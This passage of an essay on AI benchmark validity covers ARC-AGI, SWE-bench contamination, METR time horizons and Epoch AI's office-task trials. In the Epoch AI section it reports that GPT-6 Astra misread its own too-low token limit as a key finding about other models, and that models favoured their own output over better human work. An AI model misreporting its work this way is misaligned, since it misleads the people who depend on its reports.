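Suppose the first pair starts with a red shape of three squares on the left and a blue shape of five squares on the right, and only the blue shape remains afterwards. The rule might be to keep the blue shape, the one on the right or the biggest one. The second pair has a green shape of four squares on the left and a blue shape of two on the right, and only the green one remains, which rules out colour and position. In the third pair, a column of four yellow squares stands beside a squat grey block of six, and the grey block remains, so the rule isn't to keep the tallest shape either. The test grid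 has a pink shape of five squares, a red one of six and an orange one of seven, so the answer is the orange shape alone, in its original place.

Most people could solve this in seconds, because they only have to see touching squares of the same colour as one object and compare sizes. Chollet limits the puzzles to knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with, about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles use no words, arrows or other learned symbols, so that people and machines start from about the same knowledge. The match is approximate because psychologists have not settled what infants know.

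Each puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret from developers as well as from the systems, because a programmer who sees a puzzle can solve it and write the solution into a program. The program then gets the right answer because of the programmer's intelligence.

### From grids to games

Two people who tried the secret puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report that Chollet co-wrote. The winning program in a 2020 contest scored 20 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By early 2024, developers had scaled up basic language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34 percent.

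Scores then rose quickly. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 55.5 percent. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, trained on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, scored about 76 percent, or 88 percent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the test, described the late 2024 results as the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". Chollet wrote at the time that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but that it still failed some very easy ones and was not a general intelligence.

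ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, with harder grid puzzles, in March 2025. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. People can therefore solve the puzzles, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify. The top AI models scored under 5 percent that May. By the end of the year, the best contest entry had reached 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle, while the consultancy IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 Pro at 54 percent. The latest contest results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 percent and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent.

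ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of whether an agent can explore and work out the goal for itself. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, explained that ARC Prize invented the games because models had already learned about Pokémon from their training data, so a model that plays Pokémon well may be remembering rather than learning.

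At each step of ARC-AGI-3, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. To score 100 percent, it has to finish every level in no more actions than a baseline set by people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Counting actions is closer to Chollet's definition than counting solved puzzles, because the number of actions measures the agent's experience.

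The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the record. The same model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test software, which did not let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. A chess player would face a similar handicap if they had to leave the room after every move and return with only a page of notes. The model's score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense it when the reasoning grew too long.

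ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, software called a provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal.

| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
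| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The models with preserved reasoning now score so close to the maximum that their scores hardly differ. In the standard set-up, scores still differ widely, but partly because some models take better notes than others.

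### Whether ARC went the way of chess

Chess misled people about machines because a program could play brilliantly and do nothing else. A program can also do fairly well at ARC and do nothing else. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 award for the best paper, has about 7 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Qwen3-8B. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, more than any system had scored by early 2024, and about 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

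Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches without a neural network for a short set of steps that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, using built-in detectors for the basic concepts on Chollet's list. It solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, which Case and Danger consider a modest form of fluid reasoning. A second version of the program rediscovered known equations from noisy data. As with AlphaZero, however, one method produced a separate program for each job.

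The strongest contest entries also rely on a great deal of human work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The entry uses a large open model, compressed to fit on limited hardware. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder also trained the model further with reinforcement learning, and attributes the result to many such choices rather than any single one. By Chollet's standard, some of the intelligence in that score is Frieder's. But Frieder started with a general-purpose language model that could already do many other things.

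The software around a model can also contain human knowledge. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 percent. Zeng and colleagues scored 99 percent on the public games by having Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They also reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result, which would raise the average even if the second model were no better. For example, if both models were equally likely to score 60 or 100 on each game, this rule would raise the average from 80 to 90.

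Preserving a model's reasoning helps it much less than giving it a plan designed by people. The model gains a memory, which human players already have, but no knowledge of how to explore a game. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent is therefore better evidence about the model than a similar score that depends on such a plan.

High spending is a weaker objection now than it was in 2024, when o3 needed 172 times as much computation to gain 12 points. On the standard test, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,090, and 62.7 percent at maximum effort, at a cost of $26,098. Maximum effort cost less because the model reasoned longer about each action but needed far fewer actions. Both sums are still large for games that people can learn by playing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows costs next to scores because ARC Prize considers the efficient use of resources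 part of intelligence, whereas Chollet's formula leaves computation out.

The main evidence that ARC measures general intelligence better than chess did is that general-purpose models now lead on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent in the standard set-up, while the winning contest entry scored 72.56 percent. The comparison is rough because contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware. But in chess, engines are far ahead of every language model. GPT-6 Astra's high ARC score also came with wider ability, since the model is excellent at mathematics.

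That doesn't show that ARC measures the wider ability, since even unrelated skills can improve together from one generation of models to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.78 percent would also have been a very poor predictor of its mathematical ability.

In the years before 2024, models grew enormously and improved on most benchmarks but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. That changed only when developers trained them to reason at length. If the test rewarded only stored knowledge, scores on it should have risen with the others. ARC seems to have measured something that other benchmarks missed, but o3 was trained on public puzzles, so it is hard to say how much of the later jump in scores reflects it.

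Chollet's view of what ARC scores mean has become more modest. In 2019 he argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence. ARC Prize now says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person does. On this view, a machine that beats one version has closed part of the gap, and the organisers look for what remains. They plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. This is a reasonable way to guide research, but it means that a perfect score on any one version doesn't establish general intelligence, even in the view of its designers.

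### Languages that nobody has written

ARC avoids language to limit how much of the test a model can have learned beforehand. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test that uses language but makes the model's earlier learning a handicap. The researchers gave five models the rules of invented languages, without examples, and asked them to write in those languages or translate into them. The rules combined features that are rare in real languages with some that no known language has.

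An instruction of this kind might be to put every verb first, mark plurals by repeating the last syllable and treat "hot" and "cold" as unrelated words. Nearly all of a model's training text makes it likely to break these rules. A model that follows them anyway must be using what the instruction means, not just which words usually appear together.

Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model for each rule, nearly always using three prompt wordings so that the results would not depend on one. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model trained only to continue text, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The Llama model showed weaker effects, and familiar phrasing still biased all the models towards ordinary language.

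The results count strongly against the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns in their training text. They are much weaker evidence about efficiency, because nobody measured how much instruction a model needed before it got a rule right, and models get a lot of training in following unusual instructions. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that some abstraction occurs, not that models understand language as people do. All five models are well behind the current leaders, so the weaker results are probably out of date.

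### What counts as new

Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, but nobody knows these values for a language model. Even the model's developers may not know how many ARC-like puzzles are in its training data. The public ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, along with solutions and discussions. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a leading model used the test's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

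Counting all of a model's training as experience would make every language model look far less efficient than a person, since no one could read that much text in a lifetime. But Chollet wants to count only information that helps with the task, and it is unclear how much a million pages of history or computer code help with a grid puzzle. ARC scoring counts only the examples in the puzzle and ignores all earlier training, so two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts of practice.

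Keeping test items secret solves only part of this problem. According to ARC Prize, models can't memorise the games in ARC-AGI-3 because some of them stay hidden. But most chess games soon reach positions that nobody has seen before, and engineers still built programs that only play chess. Chollet criticised tests that use new levels of a familiar video game, because developers can practise on as many similar levels as they like. Once developers have studied the public ARC puzzles and generated thousands more, the hidden ones are the same kind of puzzle with new details.

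The best score on ARC-AGI-1 took five years to rise from 20 percent to above 75 percent. On ARC-AGI-2 it rose from under 5 percent to 91 percent in less than two years, and on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.51 percent to 99.9 percent in under six months. Better preparation for the tests or better models could explain the acceleration, and the last jump also depended on letting the model keep its reasoning. To separate these causes, testers would need a kind of task that developers had not seen when they trained the model. They could use it only once, because publishing the results would give every developer a reason to prepare for it.

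## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work

Once a test is public, developers can prepare for it, and a high score may reflect only the preparation. One way to check is to compare scores with results outside the test, such as performance at work. Psychologists use the term *criterion validity* for how well a score agrees with or predicts such results.

Intelligence tests earned much of their standing by predicting performance outside the test. Alfred Binet, who had studied chess players in 1894, published the first modern intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. Psychologists have since compared test scores with school marks and with supervisors' ratings of employees. Roth and colleagues (2015) pooled the school studies and estimated a correlation of 0.54. For job performance, the usual figure was 0.51 until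 Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction and lowered the estimate to 0.31. At 0.31, the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker about 60 percent of the time, which is useful to a firm hiring hundreds of people but not much help in choosing between two.

Chess ratings have no such record. If cognitive ability were the only thing connecting chess to work, the correlation between them would be the product of two others:

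0.24 × 0.31 ≈ 0.07.

An employer who always hired the stronger of two chess players would then get the better worker about 52 percent of the time.

### A trial at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with the work its own staff do. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best AI agents some of his own tasks for *How close is AI to taking my job*, and they failed every one. A larger trial in October, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

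*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI graded AI models' work against lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. On the office tasks, however, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

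An average of 82 percent can easily go with no acceptable work at all. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is

0.82<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.02.

Even if the model met each requirement 95 percent of the time, only about a third of its attempts would be usable without changes. That figure assumes that misses are independent, whereas a model that misunderstands the assignment will miss several requirements at once. Even so, the average is a poor guide to how often someone has to step in.

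The choice of tasks also helps explain why no model passed any of them. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If a trial drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it. Such a trial can show what is left to automate, but not what share of the office's work a model can already do.

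In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Epoch AI's own chess puzzles once had a similar fault. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own report may not catch many errors.

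The 17-point gap is uncertain because it is an average over only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varies by 30 points from one task to the next, that average has a margin of error of about 20 points. Epoch AI also does unusual work, and its staff decided what counted as good, so a law firm or a hospital might rank the same models differently. Nobody could correct the models along the way, so the trial measured whether they could replace an employee, and a model that fails that test may still save the employee half a day.

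### How a coding test wore out

Programmers repair software for a living, so a test made of real faults should predict something about how well a model would do their work. SWE-bench, published in 2023, uses faults from 12 open-source Python programs. A model sees a description of the fault and the code before the fix, and writes a repair. Hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. For about 18 months, announcements of new models routinely included scores on the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified.

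By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the test. The first is that many of the hidden tests were wrong. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for work beyond the description, such as three repairs when only one was described.

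These percentages are of the 138 hard problems and amount to about 82 of the full set of 500, or 16 percent. A programmer who failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, so the best model, at 80.9 percent, had almost no room left to improve legitimately.

The second reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited both a description and its fix from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement over the previous six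 months.

Companies have reasons to drop benchmarks that no longer make them look good, but OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rates this one as flawed. The benchmark was probably informative while models were scoring 20 or 50 percent, because memorized answers and faulty tests are unlikely to explain differences that large. Repairing software was as relevant to programmers' work in 2026 as in 2024, but more of the remaining difference between models' scores came from factors other than this skill.

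### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even sound tests cover only part of the job. The person in charge of a program, its *maintainer*, also wants code that others can read and that fits the rest of the program. A repair can pass every test and still duplicate something the program already does.

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's solutions passed the projects' tests on about 38 percent of the tasks, but METR judged that none was ready to be added to the projects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. The sample was small and the model is now old, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

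FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, applies this stricter standard. Version 2.0, launched on 27 October 2026, grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison, so the benchmark leaves far more room for improvement than SWE-bench Verified did. Scores on the first version also varied widely between models. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* lists Claude Fable 5 at 29.3 percent on that version's hardest section, Claude Opus 4.8 at 13.4 percent and GPT-5.5 at 5.7 percent.

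FrontierCode's scores depend more on opinion than a count of passed tests does, because maintainers disagree with one another and a grader has to predict what one of them would accept. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, since a customer's opinion of the code is part of what the benchmark is meant to predict. It would be useful to know how often maintainers accept the changes that pass FrontierCode.

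### How long a task a model can finish

METR produces the time horizons that Ho and colleagues compared with their capability scale. Skilled people first do each task, and METR records their times. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>).

Here t is the time a person needs, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's time horizon at that success rate. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. These times measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the model may need only minutes for any of them.

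Most of the early tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR had to add longer ones as models improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

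The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time hardly changes because an error that affects every human time in the same proportion also changes every horizon in the same proportion. If METR had recruited faster people for the harder tasks, however, the error would grow with task length and the trend would change too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

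The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

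Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a program can check most of the answers. This makes scoring easier for METR, and it also lets developers train models with reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. METR's November update therefore included some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their weakness on such tasks looks more like a lag than a fixed limit.

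Open-ended research shows a similar gap. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. A single paper is weak evidence for a general claim. Published methods are also ones that worked, so a typical human researcher might have fallen short on the same task.

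METR's trend has been a good guide to progress on software tasks, just as the ratings extrapolated in Dr. Dobb's were a good guide to progress in chess. Researchers have to measure separately how far the trend applies to other work.

### Whether developers work faster

Employers usually care more about what their staff can do with a model than about what the model can do alone. Experiments can measure this directly, but early results conflicted. In three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant to randomly chosen developers, who completed about 26 percent more tasks than the others. Becker and colleagues at METR (2025) had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks in projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, though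 they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

One of the models those developers used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could solve about 62 percent of SWE-bench Verified. That score did not predict the slowdown, partly because the benchmark leaves out the time people spend explaining a task to a model and repairing its work. Someone who has maintained a program for years can often fix a fault faster than they can describe it. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, one the number of tasks completed and the other the time each task took.

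METR repeated its experiment with newer tools and published an update on 24 February 2026. Developers from the first experiment now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 percent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, but METR thought they probably understated the time saved. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they declined to take part or did not submit the tasks for which they most wanted it.

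An experiment can miss a large benefit from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If the developer leaves out those four, the experiment will show no benefit. METR is redesigning its study for this reason. The problem will probably get worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

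More recent figures suggest a much larger effect but are harder to check. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The published version is heavily redacted. Anthropic's staff work with the newest models on the kind of task those models do best, so the result may not apply to an ordinary software company.

### Mathematics after chess

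Mathematics now holds a place similar to the one chess held in 1997. It is difficult and prestigious, a proof is either right or wrong, and machines have quickly overtaken people at parts of it. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

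Human mathematicians who settled a famous conjecture had usually developed new ideas and could explain them to colleagues and students, so settling one was a fairly good proxy for those abilities. A machine might find a proof that nobody learns much from, which is essentially what McCarthy complained about in computer chess.

People learn more from some proofs than from others, though. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof of it contains a completely new construction. Other mathematicians can study that construction and use it elsewhere. The declaration is a stronger argument about the purpose of mathematics than about the models' abilities, since its signatories do not deny that the models solve the problems.

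Unlike Deep Blue, the models can also do many other things. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest at mathematics, can fill in online forms, build a website and plot scientific data, according to OpenAI. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 try to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research. Mollick called the model "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with uneven abilities.

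In today's models, a high mathematics score comes with wide ability, unlike Deep Blue's high chess score, but it is a poor guide to how good a model will be at a particular job. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170, a record at the time, on a version of Epoch AI's index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. GPT-6 Astra also mistook its own low token limit for a discovery about other models.

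### What makes a score carry over

A benchmark score is more likely to predict performance in real work when the people who would pay for the work, or judges who apply their standards, decide whether it is good enough. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent.

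Those three models rank in the same order on the hardest section of the first FrontierCode, even though the other test mostly doesn't involve code. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is only a hint that a strict coding test can rank models for other work.

How well a score predicts performance also depends on the kind of work. GDPx, a benchmark released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields that its designers consider especially valuable for AI, including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. At Epoch AI, the same model finished 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Both results may be right, because a biotech firm and a research group that makes charts need different things. A customer should give more weight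 to a modest score on tasks like its own than to a high average over tasks it will never need.

A benchmark's surface resemblance to a job is not enough to show that its scores predict performance in that job. Epoch AI also tests models on the card game Slay the Spire, and Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model that plays it well may be better prepared for office work, since both involve clicking through screens over long periods. GPT-6 Astra wins 98 percent of its games at the basic difficulty. People once drew the same kind of conclusion from chess. To support it here, researchers would need to compare game scores with performance in office work across many models.

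Hardly anyone has compared benchmark scores with performance in real work on a useful scale. Zhu could predict scores on work-like benchmarks quite well from scores on other tests, but those outcomes were benchmark scores too. Epoch AI's comparison covered only six models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance. Psychologists had decades to follow up people who had taken the same intelligence test, whereas AI models may be out of date within weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 was joint leader in Epoch AI's first full trial, published in late October 2026, and Anthropic had released its successor by the middle of November.

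## How to show that a benchmark measures the ability it names

A benchmark can predict performance at work without measuring the ability it names. Suppose every question on a "reasoning" test is two pages long. A law firm might find that models with high scores make better legal assistants, but only because those models read long documents carefully. The firm could keep using the test, but the scores would not be evidence of how well a model reasons about short questions.

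Raji and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They define a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some wider phenomenon. Developers must show that the task represents the phenomenon fairly, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what that requires.

### Three accounts of validity

Suppose a psychologist wants to measure people's sense of direction. She takes them to a windowless room in a city hospital, asks them to point towards ten landmarks outside, and scores how close they come. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential accounts of validity, each of which would require something different of her.

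Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account starts with a theory. For example, a theory might predict that people with a good sense of direction get lost less often in a strange town and draw better maps of buildings they have walked through, but don't have larger vocabularies. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predicted relations a *nomological network*. They argued that "sense of direction" gets its meaning from its place in the network, and that a psychologist supports a test of it by showing that scores correlate as the theory predicts. A correlation with map drawing would be *convergent evidence*, and the lack of one with vocabulary would be *discriminant evidence*.

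Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane began instead with how people interpret and use a score. If the hospital wants to use this test to hire porters, someone has to justify every step from the pointing to the hiring. The ten landmarks have to be a fair sample, people have to score about the same if they retake the test a week later, and those who point more accurately have to find the wards faster. The consequences of using the test also count, since it might shut out good applicants who have just moved to the city and don't know the landmarks.

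In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set only two conditions for a test to be valid. The ability it is meant to measure has to exist, and differences in that ability have to cause the differences in scores. A test of sense of direction would be invalid if the high scorers did well because they had practised in the test room, even if all the test's correlations with other measures looked right.

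Freiesleben argues that AI benchmarks need Cronbach and Meehl's account. Borsboom's conditions are hard to meet because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as if it reasoned. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning. Messick and Kane's account avoids that difficulty but gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that abstract abilities usually need a theoretical network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

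To build a reasoning benchmark, Freiesleben would draw up the network before writing any questions. He suggests starting with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities that puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Developers would write a separate test for each narrow task, such as continuing a number series or judging a syllogism, and check that independent tests of the same task agree. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the results. Developers would then check whether the score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and whether it is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

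Two tests that are predicted to correlate may not. For example, some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning tests and poorly on working memory tests. Either one of the tests is bad or reasoning and working memory are less closely connected in models than in people, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is less developed than psychological theory.

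Kearns thinks it is a mistake to apply a whole theory of human abilities to language models. Ilić and Gignac tried to group benchmarks by the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that the network may have to change, but wants to start with the human one because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that they are at least necessary, because if an ability causes the scores, the predicted correlations should follow. He adds that researchers can give one model far more tests than any person would sit through, which allows a much richer network.

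Nearly all benchmark scores rise together, even when the tests cover different subjects, so almost any prediction that two abilities go together will come true, even if the theory behind it is wrong. Adding more tests would not fix this. Predictions that two abilities are unrelated, or that training one will leave the other unchanged, are a much harder test of the theory.

Borsboom's question about causes is also worth asking, even where nobody can fully answer it. Repeating digits, for instance, would fit well into a network of abilities based on data from children. A computer repeats them differently, but the network would show the difference only if someone also tested the computer on the other abilities.

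### The argument for chess, step by step

These accounts can be combined to test the claim that a higher chess rating means higher general intelligence.

The first step is to check how much of the named ability the benchmark's tasks cover. Chess covers only a little of general intelligence. It requires planning, calculation and memory for positions, but involves no language, no hidden information and no understanding of other people beyond guessing their next move. A narrow test can be enough for people, since Raven's matrices use only abstract patterns and are just as narrow, but scores on them still track IQ closely. This works only because human abilities tend to correlate, and we can't assume that a machine's abilities do.

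The argument that a chess rating measures a wider ability also depends on how the player chooses moves. Beginners have to work out much of what a master recognises from memory, so a rating gap of the same size may reflect different abilities at different levels. This weakens the argument for people, and the argument fails for machines. Deep Blue found its moves by a search that was useless for almost everything else, so its rating could not be evidence of wider ability.

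A measure of intelligence should correlate strongly with other measures of it. Chess lacks this convergent evidence in people, because chess skill correlates with cognitive ability at only about 0.24. Chess engines cannot take the other tests, so no correlation can be calculated for them. Language models can take them, but the correlation of 0.34 between chess and general capability came from only ten models, which is too few to establish a relationship.

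Discriminant evidence would show that chess ratings correlate more strongly with intelligence than with anything else that could explain them. Even among the Oxfordshire schoolchildren, where chess looked most like an intelligence test, chess scores correlated more strongly with practice than with IQ.

The rating should also predict something outside chess. Research connects intelligence test scores with school marks and job performance, but there is no comparable body of research for chess ratings. In the largest school trial, chess lessons produced no lasting benefit in other subjects. This makes ratings hard to compare between players who have practised different amounts, though it does not refute the claim that chess measures general intelligence. The copy of AlphaZero that trained on chess is the extreme case, because all its practice taught it only chess.

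A chess rating is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in people, and better evidence among children and beginners than among masters. It is no evidence of intelligence in an engine, because that claim fails the second step and good results at the later steps could not make up for that. The narrower claim that the rating predicts who will win at chess passes every step.

### The same steps for a science benchmark

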